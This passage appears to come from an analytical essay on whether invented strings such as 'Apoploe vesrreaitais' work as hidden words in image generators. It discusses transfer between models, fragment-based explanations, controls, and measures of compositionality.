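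The 40 prompts would also suit a test of invented strings. With four seeds per prompt, each string would need 160 images. Four images are too few to judge a string in any single prompt, but enough to identify which prompts need a larger sample.

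## Does the string work in other models, and where does its meaning come from?

A string can work as a word in one image generator and do nothing in another, so a failure to transfer doesn't refute the claim about DALL-E 2. A successful transfer is more informative because it gives evidence about where the association comes from. If two separately trained models both generate birds for "Apoploe vesrreaitais", they probably share whatever causes the birds, which could be a tokenizer, a text encoder, some training captions, or a human language that supplies the string's parts.

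The measure of transfer is much like the context contrast:

transfer contrast = p(concept | new model, string) − p(concept | new model, control)

Testing a string in a new model requires running the control strings there too, because models differ in what they draw for nonsense. Midjourney, for example, often draws birds. The test should also include ordinary nouns, since a model that can't draw nightjars won't draw them for any string.

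### Four ways to change the model

A second model can differ from the first in its training seed, version, text encoder or architecture. Each change removes some possible causes of the string's meaning and leaves others in place.

| Change | What usually stays the same | If the concept persists | If the concept disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training seed | Captions, tokenizer, design | The captions or the design produce it | It was probably an accident of one training run |
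| New version | Much of the training data, sometimes the text encoder | Little follows, because the versions share so much | The developer changed something the string relied on |
| New text encoder | The image network's design and training images | It has a source outside the old encoder | It probably depended on the old encoder or its tokenizer |
| New architecture for the image network | Text encoder, captions | The encoder or the captions probably supply it | The old image network contributed to it |

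A training seed fixes the randomness of training, including the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Retraining DALL-E 2 with a new seed would have been the cleanest test for a private code, since nothing else would have changed. But only OpenAI could have done it, and it would have had to pay for the training twice. Other researchers could train several small generators on the same public captions with different seeds, although a small model may lack associations that a large one learns.

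Comparing two versions of one product takes much less work but gives much weaker evidence. For example, Midjourney's default images recurred across versions 6.0 and 6.1, but there was no sign that the prompts had a meaning in either version.

Comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion is a fairly good way to test the text encoder's role. Version 1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP, while version 2 uses OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation with the same tokenizer but different training data. A string that works in version 1.5 but fails in version 2 probably relies on something OpenAI's encoder learned, not just on how the tokenizer splits it. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the image network was also retrained. Fraser hasn't yet tried "crashax" or his other two strings outside version 1.5, so his results don't show whether they work in other models.

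Two generators that use the same text encoder do not provide independent evidence about a string's meaning. If a string has an odd vector in CLIP, every generator that uses that copy of CLIP receives the same vector, so even ten of them could produce similar images for that one reason.

### The Latin bird names

The best-known explanation for DALL-E 2's birds concerns the tokenizer. Millière ran Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of the swift and weaver families, through CLIP's tokenizer and found that their initial tokens also occur at the start of "Apoploe vesrreaitais". He suggests that this overlap may at least partly explain the birds. The Conversation also pointed out the resemblance to Apodidae.

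Common words that begin with "apo", such as "apology" and "apostle", are usually single tokens, so the fragment "apo" appears mostly in rarer words. These include Latin species names, which people often attach to photographs, so a fragment of a bird's Latin name could plausibly be associated with images of birds.

The weakness of this explanation is that it came after the string was known to produce birds. Biologists have named thousands of families, and someone who knows the output will look for a match among bird families. If the string had produced fish, the same letters could have been used to explain that too, because Apogonidae are the cardinalfishes and Plotosidae are the eeltail catfishes. Millière presents the overlap as a possibility, and he reports no test in which he removed the shared tokens.

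The string's overall look may matter as much as its first few letters. Millière found that pseudo-Latin names, which imitate the two-part names of species, reliably produced pictures of organisms in more than one model. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" has two parts and looks vaguely Latin, so it might have produced some sort of animal whatever fragments it contained. The matched controls should therefore be other two-part, Latin-looking names that lack "apo" and "plo", because random letters would be too easy to beat. Quite a large share of the images from these controls could show birds.

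### Words that Millière built on purpose

Daras and Dimakis started from strings that DALL-E 2 had drawn and looked for their meanings. Millière instead chose a concept and built a string for it. This fixed the proposed meaning before any image existed, which avoids fitting a meaning to the pictures.

In one method, which he calls macaronic prompting after a traditional term for mixtures of languages, he combined parts of words that mean the same thing in several languages. He made "uccoisegeljaros" from the German "Vögel", Italian "uccelli", French "oiseaux" and Spanish "pájaros", which all mean "birds", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. He did the same for nine other concepts, including "insekafetti" for bugs, "coniglapkaninc" for rabbits and "feuerpompbomber" for firefighters. He writes that the sample images for these nine were highly consistent and that he did not cherry-pick them.

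The bird hybrids complicate the token explanation because they don't seem to need an exact match of tokens. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines pieces of the four source words, cut roughly where CLIP's tokenizer splits them. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" cut across those boundaries, but Millière found that they worked just as well. The encoder may have learned to handle misspellings, where different tokens must lead to the same meaning, or the new fragments may still occur in enough bird words to be associated with birds.

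His other method, evocative prompting, uses strings that resemble a whole category of words without containing a meaningful piece of any. Besides the imitation species names, he tried invented medicines ("vacyloraxin") and invented places. "Woldenbüchel" gave views of a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" gave an old Italian town. When he put English fragments into pseudo-Latin, the results became more specific:

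| String | English source words | Pictures from DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| scariosus ferocianensis | scary, ferocious | Creepy-crawlies such as scorpions |
| cutiosus adorablensis | cute, adorable | Cute mammals |
| watosus swimensis | water, swimming | Aquatic animals |
| flyosus wingensis | flying, winged | Flying insects |

The parts of the string "flyosus wingensis" suggest an animal that flies. The string produced images of insects, though it would suit birds equally well. Daras and Dimakis's DALL-E 2 string similarly produced birds in some styles and flying insects in others. A string that takes only a broad idea from its parts could behave this way, with the rest of the prompt or the seed determining the details.

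These experiments show that inherited fragments can be enough to produce a concept, but not how often they do, because Millière scored none of the images, ran no control strings, and gives no count of the hybrids he tried and dropped. He shows four pictures for each bird hybrid, and even if all four contain a bird, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate goes down to 51%. Still, he chose the concepts in advance and succeeded with many of them, so luck is a less likely explanation here than it is for the strings from DALL-E 2's drawings.

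### From DALL-E 2 to DALL-E mini

Millière also tried some of his strings in DALL-E mini, a free model from other developers that has little in common with DALL-E 2 besides the name. It does not use diffusion, it was trained on different data, and its tokenizer may split words differently.

| String | Source | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | Words for "butterfly" | Butterflies | Butterflies |
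| farpapmaripterling | Words for "butterfly" | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | Words for "birds" | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Words for "lizard" | Lizards | Houses |
| Beaussoncour | Imitation of a French place name | A historic French town | French portraits in a 17th-century style |

"Maripofarterling" is the most useful of these. The two models have different architectures, data and tokenizers, so they mainly share the human languages in their captions. That supports the view that the string gets its meaning from words such as "mariposa", "farfalla" and "Schmetterling". If DALL-E 2 had a private code, it would be hard to explain why the string works in both models.

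The failures fit the same account, since a fragment can help only if the second model's tokenizer preserves it and the captions that model was trained on include enough of the source language. They also show that the effect is fragile. DALL-E mini produced mushrooms for "farpapmaripterling", even though the string differs from "maripofarterling" mainly in the order and length of its pieces. Ordinary misspellings usually confuse human readers less.

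Millière suggests that the houses could count as successes because "Voiscellpajaraux" looks French. DALL-E mini may have responded to the look of the whole string by drawing French architecture, as it drew French portraits for "Beaussoncour". This is possible, but he proposed it after seeing the houses, and it fits "eidelucertlagarzard" less well because that string mixes German, Italian, Spanish and French. An easy check is to run twenty new French-looking strings and twenty that look German or Finnish. If DALL-E mini draws houses equally often for all of them, a house may just be one of its default images.

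He also observes that some strings worked in DALL-E 2 but not in DALL-E mini, while the reverse did not seem to happen, and he suggests that larger models may respond more readily to hybrids. The same asymmetry would appear if he first chose his strings by testing them in DALL-E 2 and then tried them in other models. To measure a transfer rate, a researcher would have to generate hybrids by a fixed rule, run them all in both models, and report every result.

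### Letters that suggest shapes

Alper and Averbuch-Elor provide better numbers on transfer between models. They ran all 648 of their "sharp" and "round" nonsense words, such as "kitaki" and "bodubo", through Stable Diffusion and three other generators. The table gives the share of pairs in which the "sharp" word scored as sharper, which would be 50% by chance.

| Generator | "Sharp" word scored sharper | Images per word |
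|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 74% | 50 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 63% | 1 |
| GALIP | 62% | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 59% | 1 |

If we treat the 324 words of each type as independent, a generator without any such tendency would usually score between about 45.5% and 54.5%. All four generators scored above that range. The effect looks weaker in the other three, but this could be an artefact, because averaging 50 images removes most of the seed noise that remains in a single image. The researchers also set Kandinsky's guidance scale to 1, which turns off the usual amplification of the prompt.

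The association holds across generators with different training data, encoders and architectures, although each new generator changes more than one of these at once. GALIP's training data included none of the LAION images used to train Stable Diffusion, so those images cannot be the association's only source. GALIP is also a generative adversarial network, an older design that makes an image in one pass. DeepFloyd-IF encodes prompts with T5, a language model trained only on text, so it is the most similar of the four to recent generators that use language models as encoders.

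Two larger text encoders trained without images ordered the words correctly in 76% and 74% of pairs, and two smaller ones in 53% and 50%. So at least some of the association seems learnable from text, presumably because English words with certain letters tend to have certain kinds of meaning.

Even when a kind of string is associated with sharp shapes in several models, a particular string of that kind may not be. Alper and Averbuch-Elor ranked 648 words, including "kiki" and "bouba", by sharpness and measured the gap between those two in percentile points. The gap was 80 points in Stable Diffusion, but only −4 and 4 points in Kandinsky with prompts in Finnish and Indonesian. Across all 648 words, the "sharp" ones still scored sharper in 69% of pairs in Finnish and 67% in Indonesian. The wording of an English prompt had a similar effect on CLIP's text encoder. With "a [string] item", "bouba"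 ranked 35 points sharper than "kiki", while the figure for all the words stayed at 75%.

The tendency is also small in the pictures themselves. To check the result without CLIP, the researchers used a program to count the corners in each image. Pictures from "sharp" words averaged 12.75 corners, and those from "round" words averaged 11.47. Their significance test overstates the certainty because it treated all 32,400 images as independent, although each word produced 50 of them. But the difference is in the expected direction, which partly addresses the concern that the CLIP-based results only reflected CLIP's own associations.

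Alper and Averbuch-Elor leave open whether the models associate shapes with letters or with the speech sounds they imply. Some of the "sharp" letters, such as k and x, are angular on the page, and some "round" ones, such as o and b, are curved, so a generator that drew shapes resembling the letters would show much the same pattern. *IPA-CLIP* (2023) gives a reason to treat sound and spelling separately. In its tests with nonsense words, an encoder trained on phonetic symbols reflected the similarity between consonants more accurately than CLIP did from ordinary spelling.

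The meaning could also come from descriptions of the experiment, since "kiki" and "bouba" appear in textbooks. Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched about two billion mostly English captions from LAION and found only 12 that contained both words and weren't about the name Boubacar. Earlier work had found that Stable Diffusion struggles with concepts that have fewer than 10,000 examples. In its tests of models that match names to pictures, *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) replaced "kiki" and "bouba" with less familiar invented words of the same two kinds.

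Since June 2022, news articles have paired the DALL-E 2 string "Apoploe vesrreaitais" with pictures of birds, and any later model could have learned the link from them. A model trained on captions collected before then, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, is therefore better than a newer one for testing whether DALL-E 2's strings work in other models.

### Strings that fall between two words

A nonsense string may contain traces of several words with different meanings. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, measured what Stable Diffusion 1.4 does with a mixture of that sort. They took 1,000 random pairs of common nouns, encoded "a photo of a [noun]" for each noun, and mixed the two encodings in a chosen ratio:

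mixture = r × encoding of noun A + (1 − r) × encoding of noun B

They generated ten images from each mixture and used CLIP to detect which nouns appeared. At the halfway point, both nouns appeared together in at least two of the ten images for 62% of the pairs. For 86% of the pairs, each noun appeared in at least two images, though not necessarily the same ones. "Calf" and "cave" gave a calf in a cave, and "armour" and "spider" gave an armoured spider.

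The detector probably gave some false positives. When a noun made up only a tenth of the mixture, it still counted as present for about 21% of the pairs. Testing each set of images for an unrelated third noun would have shown how many such detections to expect by chance.

These mixtures suggest an explanation for "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs in about half of its images and mostly other animals in the rest. If its vector lay between the vectors for several animals, the seed could determine which one appeared. This is only a conjecture, because a typed string doesn't receive an average of two encodings. The text encoder processes all the string's fragments together, and the result may be nowhere near the midpoint.

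Matsuhira and colleagues also generate images from nonsense words, but their work can't establish where an ordinary model's associations come from. They replaced the text encoder with one they had previously trained to place each nonsense word near real words that sound like it, so their system is designed to depict things with similar-sounding names.

### Tracing a string to its source

A researcher can test for inherited associations by altering a string and counting again. The example in the table is "Apoploe vesrreaitais", on the assumption that the tokenizer makes "apo" and "plo" separate tokens.

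| Change | If the fragments supply the birds | If only the whole string does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep "apoploe" and replace the second word | Birds mostly remain | Birds fall to the control level |
| Keep the same tokens in a new order | Birds mostly remain | Birds fall to the control level |
| Change a letter near the end | Birds mostly remain | Birds may disappear |
| Replace "apo" and "plo" with other fragments | Birds fall to the control level | Birds fall to the control level |

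Replacing the fragments can't by itself separate the two explanations, because the birds should vanish under either one. It has to be paired with a change that leaves the fragments intact. A further check is to put "apo" and "plo" into twenty new pseudo-Latin names. If those also produce more birds than names without the fragments, the effect comes from the fragments and not from anything special about the published string.

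Changing one letter can alter a string's tokens a little or a lot. In the toy tokenizer that learned "low" and a word-final "er", the word "lower" splits into those two tokens. Changing the "e" to "a" gives "lowar", which keeps "low", while changing the "o" to "e" gives "lewer", which keeps only "er". Researchers should run the tokenizer on every altered string and compare changes that break a token with changes that don't. The same applies to reordering, because pieces typed in a new order may merge into different tokens.

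Measuring a string's distance from "bird" in an open text encoder takes no images at all. A single word is a crude target, though, and Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method for shapes could be adapted. They added up the vectors of ten adjectives such as "spiky", subtracted those of ten such as "plump", and scored each string by how far its vector pointed in the resulting direction. For birds, the calculation would be:

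bird score = v · w, where w = sum of vectors for bird words − sum of vectors for other animal words

Here v is the string's vector, and both v and w are scaled to length 1. Without subtracting the other animals, a pseudo-Latin string might score highly just for suggesting wildlife. Like any single similarity score, this one needs controls, and a few hundred other pseudo-Latin names would be enough.

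Alper and Averbuch-Elor also wrote a program that looks for the real word behind a nonsense one. For each of about 8,300 simple English words, it multiplies two numbers:

score = CLIP similarity of word and images × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer word)

"Edits" is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one spelling into the other. The word "doughnut" has eight letters and is five edits from "donudo", so its spelling factor is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. The program still linked the two because "doughnut" was the best combined match for the spelling and the pictures. An association with no plausible source word would be more surprising, although this program would miss sources in Latin or Swedish. It will also return a best match for every string, so its scores should be compared with those for shuffled pairs of strings and images.

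### Strings that a search algorithm finds

Algorithms can also search for such strings. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), by Wen, Jain and colleagues, describes one that starts from an image and searches for text that matches it. The algorithm keeps a set of adjustable vectors. At each step, it swaps them for the nearest vectors of real tokens, uses CLIP to measure how well the resulting text matches the image, and uses the error to adjust the original vectors. The search ends with actual tokens, unlike textual inversion, which can end with a vector that no typed text produces. The prompts it finds often mix recognisable words with fragments and symbols.

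A successful search shows that strange-looking strings with a chosen effect exist. This is not very surprising, because CLIP's 49,152 tokens can form more than 10³⁷ eight-token sequences, and some will lie close to almost any concept. Their existence does not show that the model has a hidden vocabulary. An optimised string could still pass the tests for a word, but only if it passed them on new seeds and in contexts that the search had not used.

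Optimised strings are also useful for studying transfer, because the researcher knows what they were built to match. A string tuned to CLIP should work in other generators that use the same encoder. If it also works in a generator with an unrelated tokenizer and encoder, the most likely reason is that it contains recognisable words, which the researcher can test by deleting them.

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), Duan, Zhao and colleagues searched for strings that people find unreadable but that language models treat much like the ordinary text they came from. Some of the strings also worked in models other than those used in the search. Their analysis suggests that the models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the relevant words that remain. If so, these strings also inherit their meaning, because they still contain enough of the original text.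 The study tested models that produce text, so it can't show that image generators work the same way.

### Does an inherited meaning count?

Even if experiments traced the birds to fragments of Latin names, it would be reasonable to call "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a word in DALL-E 2, provided that it passed the tests across seeds, controls and contexts. Those tests measure a string's effect on the images, not its origin. People also make words from parts of older ones, and "brunch" is still a word even though it comes from "breakfast" and "lunch". On this view, an image generator does something like word-formation when it responds to Millière's strings.

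The opposing view is that if a string's meaning is inherited, there is no hidden vocabulary to find. A hidden vocabulary would be a stock of words that a model already has and that people could discover one by one. A model that responds to fragments instead has a general tolerance for misspelled, mixed and imitation words, so it produces a response to any new string on the spot. In the same way, someone can understand "brid" as "bird" without having an extra word in their vocabulary.

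The comparison with "brunch" is weaker than it looks because English speakers have settled on a meaning that the parts alone don't determine. The same blend could have meant a packed lunch eaten at breakfast time. Nothing similar has happened to "uccoisegeljaros", which means "birds" only because all its parts do. So the second view seems right about Daras and Dimakis's claim, even if some inherited strings function as words. Those strings would be evidence of flexible reading, not of a vocabulary that belongs to the model.

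That conclusion depends on the string's meaning being predictable from its parts, which researchers can test. Before generating any images, they could ask people who know several languages, or a language model, to guess what the string depicts. "Flyosus wingensis" would be easy to guess. If a string produced the same concept on nearly every seed and in varied prompts, but guessers consistently missed that concept, it would be a much better candidate for a hidden word. The test isn't perfect, because guessers may overlook a source that the model learned, such as the name of a brand or village.

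### Rewritten prompts and retired models

Many commercial services make these tests hard to run because users don't control the text that reaches the generator. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrote and expanded each prompt before the image was generated, and OpenAI's API returned the revised text with the picture. If the language model turned "Apoploe vesrreaitais" into "a colourful tropical bird on a branch", the picture would show only that the generator can draw a bird from an English description. The bird would come from the language model, which had either guessed a meaning or learned about the 2022 claim.

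Prompt rewriting can distort every test, not just tests of transfer. Reusing one rewritten prompt across many seeds would make the string look very stable, while a new rewrite for each image could make a stable string look erratic. Researchers can see the rewriting if the service returns the revised prompt, but otherwise they can't rule it out. Generators that run on researchers' own computers are therefore much better for this work, because researchers know the exact tokens and can inspect any text encoder.

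Most people can no longer use the original system. OpenAI shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in its API on the same day. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that the DALL-E tool inside ChatGPT was also closing. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but it does not promise this for any particular model.

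The three models OpenAI recommended as replacements for DALL-E 2 are also due to shut down, between October 2026 and February 2027. A researcher who finds a promising string in one of them may have only months to repeat the experiment. If the string then failed in the next model, that could not show whether the original finding was wrong.

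## Do the strings combine as words do?

A prompt that combines two invented strings can succeed to different degrees. Both concepts may appear in the picture, which is co-occurrence. The picture may also show the stated relation between them, such as a bird eating a bug rather than perching beside it. And the pattern may extend to pairs that nobody had tried when the researchers wrote down their predictions. Evidence of composition has to come from relations and new pairs, because a model can achieve co-occurrence by treating the prompt as an unordered list of things to draw.

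### Birds eating bugs

Daras and Dimakis combined two of their strings in only one prompt, "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". They report that some of the images showed birds eating bugs, but not how many. Two strings don't automatically put two concepts in one picture, since pairs of strings that produced default images in Midjourney still produced default images when combined. But a separate association for each string would be enough to put both concepts in the picture.

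Suppose the bird string works in 90% of images, an assumed figure, and the bugs string in 50%, based on the paper's "about half". If neither string affects the other, both animals will appear in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of images. Even if the two are not independent, the share must lie between 40% and 50% as long as each string keeps its own rate. We should therefore expect success in "some" images if the two strings merely add their concepts to the picture.

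The invented strings aren't needed to explain the eating either, because the prompt contains the English word "eating". Birds eat insects in many ordinary photographs, so a model that draws a bird for the first string may put an insect in its beak whatever follows the verb. Replacing the bugs string with control strings would show how often this happens. Only a higher rate of insects with the bugs string would be evidence that the string contributes them. The bird string needs the same check, because a model prompted to show something eating bugs is likely to draw a bird.

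### Swapping the roles

Eating has two roles, the eater and the eaten. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space* compares such roles to the arguments of a function, to use the short title of *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). In that notation, eating(bird, bug) and eating(bug, bird) contain the same parts but describe different scenes. A test of composition should therefore swap the strings. With A for the bird string and B for the bugs string:

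order effect = p(bird eats bug | A eating B) − p(bird eats bug | B eating A)

Both prompts contain the same strings and verb. If the model ignores their order, the familiar scene will be equally common in both sets of images, so the order effect will be zero. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Prompt | Bird eats bug | Bug eats bird |
|---|---|---|
| [bird string] eating [bugs string] | 14 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
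| [bugs string] eating [bird string] | 13 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| a bird eating a bug | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| a bug eating a bird | 22 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

The strings produce the expected scene, a bird eating a bug, in about a third of the images. Swapping their order changes that rate by only 2.5 percentage points, so the model is probably drawing the familiar scene regardless of which animal should eat the other. Swapping the English words changes the rate by 35 points. Word order clearly matters in English, although a bird still eats a bug in more than half of the images from the reversed prompt.

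A single pair of strings is too little evidence, so the test needs a grid of combinations. Five noun strings make 20 ordered pairs, and joining each pair with four relations, such as "eating", "chasing", "carrying" and "to the left of", gives 80 prompts, or 800 images at ten seeds each. Before generating any images, the researchers should write down the scene they expect from each prompt, using only the meanings they found for the strings individually. They should also run the same prompts with English nouns, and then with matched control strings, in place of the five strings.

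As with seeds, the researchers can use part of the grid to choose strings and settings, but they should base their verdict on pairs they have held back. The generator doesn't learn from being tested, but the researchers could still choose strings or settings that happened to work by luck, and the held-back pairs guard against this.

### Lizards, butterflies and firefighters

Millière put some of the strings he built from real words into English sentences and reports that DALL-E 2 combined them "with some success". His paper shows images for the four prompts in the table.

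| Prompt | Intended scene | How the scene could appear without composition |
|---|---|---|
| eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling, digital art | A lizard eating a butterfly | Lizards commonly eat insects |
| A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuerpompbomber | A butterfly landing on a firefighter | The reverse would be absurd, so the roles need no word order |
| A fantastical hybrid creature, part eidelucertlagarzard and part maripofarterling, digital art | A creature that is half lizard, half butterfly | The order of the parts makes no difference |
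| A man in a state of exaspenttausacion | An exasperated man | The prompt contains only one invented string |

These prompts meet some of the requirements. The intended meanings were fixed, and the string for "lizard" appears in two different constructions. Butterflies also rarely land on firefighters in ordinary pictures, so the model is less likely to reproduce a common image, which makes this scene better evidence than birds eating bugs. Still, a model that only drew a butterfly and a firefighter close together would often produce something that looked like a landing.

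The hybrid creature shows that two strings can affect the same object, but image generators readily blend concepts. When Matsuhira and colleagues mixed the encodings of "armour" and "spider", they got an armoured spider without using any grammar. The words "hybrid creature" also explicitly describe a blend.

Millière didn't swap roles, run control strings or count successes, so his prompts don't meet the stronger demands. He also notes that complex prompts of this kind need English, or another well-represented language, to supply their syntax, as the prompt for birds eating bugs does.

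He also tried invented adjectives in prompts such as "A very creepooky person", where "creepooky" combines "creepy" and "spooky". He shows results for this prompt from both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini. Adjectives would be useful in the grid because they test whether a string changes the right object. In "a creepooky dog and a happy cat", only the dog should look creepy.

### How well English words combine

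Image generators often fail to follow English word order, particularly when the prompt reverses a familiar scene. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested five generators on ten actions. Each action had a usual direction, such as "cat chasing mouse", and a reversed one, "mouse chasing cat". They generated 40 images for each action in each direction, half of them from prompts with detailed spatial descriptions. An AI system then scored how well every image fitted each direction.

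| Generator | Usual prompt: fit to reversed direction | Reversed prompt: fit to reversed direction | Reversed prompt: fit to usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 57.7 | 56.6 | 79.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 73.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 51.3 | 59.5 | 80.4 |
| AuraFlow2 | 60.8 | 74.6 | 84.7 |
| DALL-E 3 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 84.9 |

The scores run up to 100 and measure fit, not the share of correct images. In all five generators, images from the reversed prompt fitted the usual direction better than the reversed one. The first two columns of scores show that reversing the prompt raised the fit to the reversed direction by about 14 points in AuraFlow2 and 8 in DALL-E 3, but lowered it by a point in SDXL. Failing a role swap in SDXL would therefore not set invented strings apart from ordinary words like "cat" and "mouse".

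Malakouti and Kovashka think the rarity of mice chasing cats in the training images only partly explains the failure, because the models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which must be rare too. They suggest that the many pictures of cats chasing mice overwhelm the reversed prompt. Reversing "birds eating bugs" would have the same problem, so the grid should include pairs without a strong usual direction. Even such pairs can fail. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 images and did far worse on "a cat chasing a dog". In the failures, the animals either didn't interact or had swapped roles.

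More recent models do better on simple relations, as results on the GenEval benchmark show. According to *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026), GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects, places them correctly ("left of", "above") and gives each its own colour (attribute binding). In the table, the score for Nano Banana 2 comes from *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) and the others from *LLaDA-Image* (2026).

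| Model | Two objects | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-Image 2512 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Janus Pro | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

All four models put both objects in the picture much more reliably than they arranged or coloured them. Nano Banana 2 included both objects in 96% of cases but gave them the right colours in only 65%. So even with ordinary words, the presence of both objects doesn't show that a model has combined the words' meanings correctly.

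The exact figures are less trustworthy than the pattern. *EPIC* (2026) calls the original GenEval substantially saturated and reports that its evaluator rejected some images that a newer AI judge accepted. Such errors could partly explain Qwen-Image 2512's low position score. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) explains that the developers of GenEval 2, a harder successor with 800 prompts, wanted to address both problems. SenseNova-U1.5 lists overall GenEval 2 scores of 0.42 for Qwen-Image and 0.31 for another model, Z-Image.

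Results for prompts with several relations also depend on the judge. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists published scores of 65.6 for Qwen-Image, 72.7 for GPT-Image-1 and 72.6 for Nano Banana, out of 100. Qwen-Image scored 80.0 in the paper's own evaluation. That 14-point difference for one model is bigger than any difference between the three models' published scores, so researchers must use the same judge for invented strings and English words.

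These results suggest a pass mark that doesn't penalise a weak string twice. A picture can show the right relation only if both concepts are present, so the fair measure is:

relation rate = images with both concepts and the right relation ÷ images with both concepts

For Qwen-Image, the position score divided by the two-object score is 0.76 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.83. This estimate is rough because GenEval uses different prompts for the two categories. If the objects for two invented strings appeared together in 45% of images, and the strings combined as well as English nouns, the right spatial relation would appear in about 37% of all images (0.45 × 0.83). A result near 37% would pass, even though it is well below 76%, because the strings would be weak on the seed test but not in how they combine.

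### Measuring composition in an invented code

Researchers have faced a similar problem with artificial agents that develop their own codes. In a typical experiment, a sender network is given an object and produces a sequence of symbols, which a receiver network uses to try to identify the object. The agents start without a language, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether the symbols behave like words.

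One measure, topographic similarity, goes back to Brighton and Kirby's *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings* (2006). In a compositional language, similar meanings tend to have similar signals. In their example, "large olive tench" shares parts of its signal, and therefore parts of its meaning, with "large olive pike". Brighton and Kirby treat compositionality as a matter of degree. To quantify it, researchers take every pair of messages, measure how far apart the two meanings are and how far apart the two signals are, and calculate the correlation between the two distances.

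Here are two codes for the same four meanings.

| Meaning | Ordered code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| red bird | ka | ka |
| red fish | ki | mi |
| blue bird | ma | ma |
| blue fish | mi | ki |

The distance between two meanings is the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between two signals is the number of letters that differ. In the ordered code, the first letter gives the colour and the second the animal. Red bird ("ka") and red fish ("ki") differ in one attribute and one letter, while red bird and blue fish ("mi") differ in both attributes and both letters. The distances match for all six pairs, so the topographic similarity is 1.

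In the scrambled code, "ka" and "mi" share no letters although both mean something red, while "ka" and "ki" share a letter but mean opposite combinations. The correlation across the six pairs is −0.5. Both codes are equally unambiguous, so a receiver that had memorised all four signals would make no mistakes with either. The measure detects only whether parts of the signal correspond to parts of the meaning.

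For image generators, one could compare the distances between prompts with the distances between the scenes they produce. The score would need careful interpretation, because drawing the right objects together raises it even if their roles are wrong. Suppose a model is given all 90 prompts of the form "[string] eating [string]" for ten animals of different sizes, and it always draws both animals but makes the larger one the eater. The topographic similarity is still about 0.4 if distance means the number of roles filled by a different animal. The role swap would reveal that word order has no effect on this model's images.

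Another measure comes from Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. Tree reconstruction error measures how well one can rebuild a whole from its parts. For things made of two parts, a and b, it comes to:

error = average of δ(f(x), v_a ∗ v_b)

Here f(x) is the actual representation of the whole, such as a message or a vector, and ∗ is a rule for combining parts. The method searches for the values of v_a, v_b and every other part that bring the rebuilt wholes as close as possible to the actual ones. The distance that remains is δ, which is zero when composition is perfect. Andreas tried the measure on vectors for English phrases, with addition as the rule. "Polo shirt" and "application form" were among the phrases with the lowest error, and "nest egg" and "lip service" were among those with the highest, as expected for idioms.

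The researcher has to restrict the rule beforehand. Otherwise the rule could simply list the right answer for every combination, like the table of whole prompts in the discussion of random meanings, and the error would be zero for any code. The choice of rule also determines what the measure can detect. Addition gives the same result in either order, so it can't distinguish a bird eating a bug from a bug eating a bird. For messages in which order mattered, Andreas transformed the parts differently before adding them.

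A code that conveys nothing can also have a low error. Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents and found that many of the low-error codes were trivial, such as sending the same message for every object. An image generator that drew one default image for every combination of strings would also have an error of zero. The measure is therefore useful only for strings already shown to produce distinct images.

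### Codes that work without word-like parts

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a code needs parts with their own meanings to describe new combinations. It used a version of Lewis's signalling game in which objects had two to four attributes, each with up to 100 possible values. The agents trained on 90% of the combinations and then had to communicate about the rest. For example, an agent might see blue triangles and red circles in training, but no blue circle until the test.

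When there were enough possible objects, the agents handled new combinations almost perfectly. But how well they did was largely unrelated to how compositional their codes were, as measured by topographic similarity and two other metrics. Only 4 of 141 experimental settings showed a significant correlation with any of the three. In one setting examined closely, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

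In one of the more readable codes, each message had three symbols. The third symbol alone let the receiver identify one attribute 89% of the time, and the second alone let it identify the other 68% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but it settled the cases in which the others were ambiguous. Its meaning depended on the rest of the message, so no dictionary entry could have defined it.

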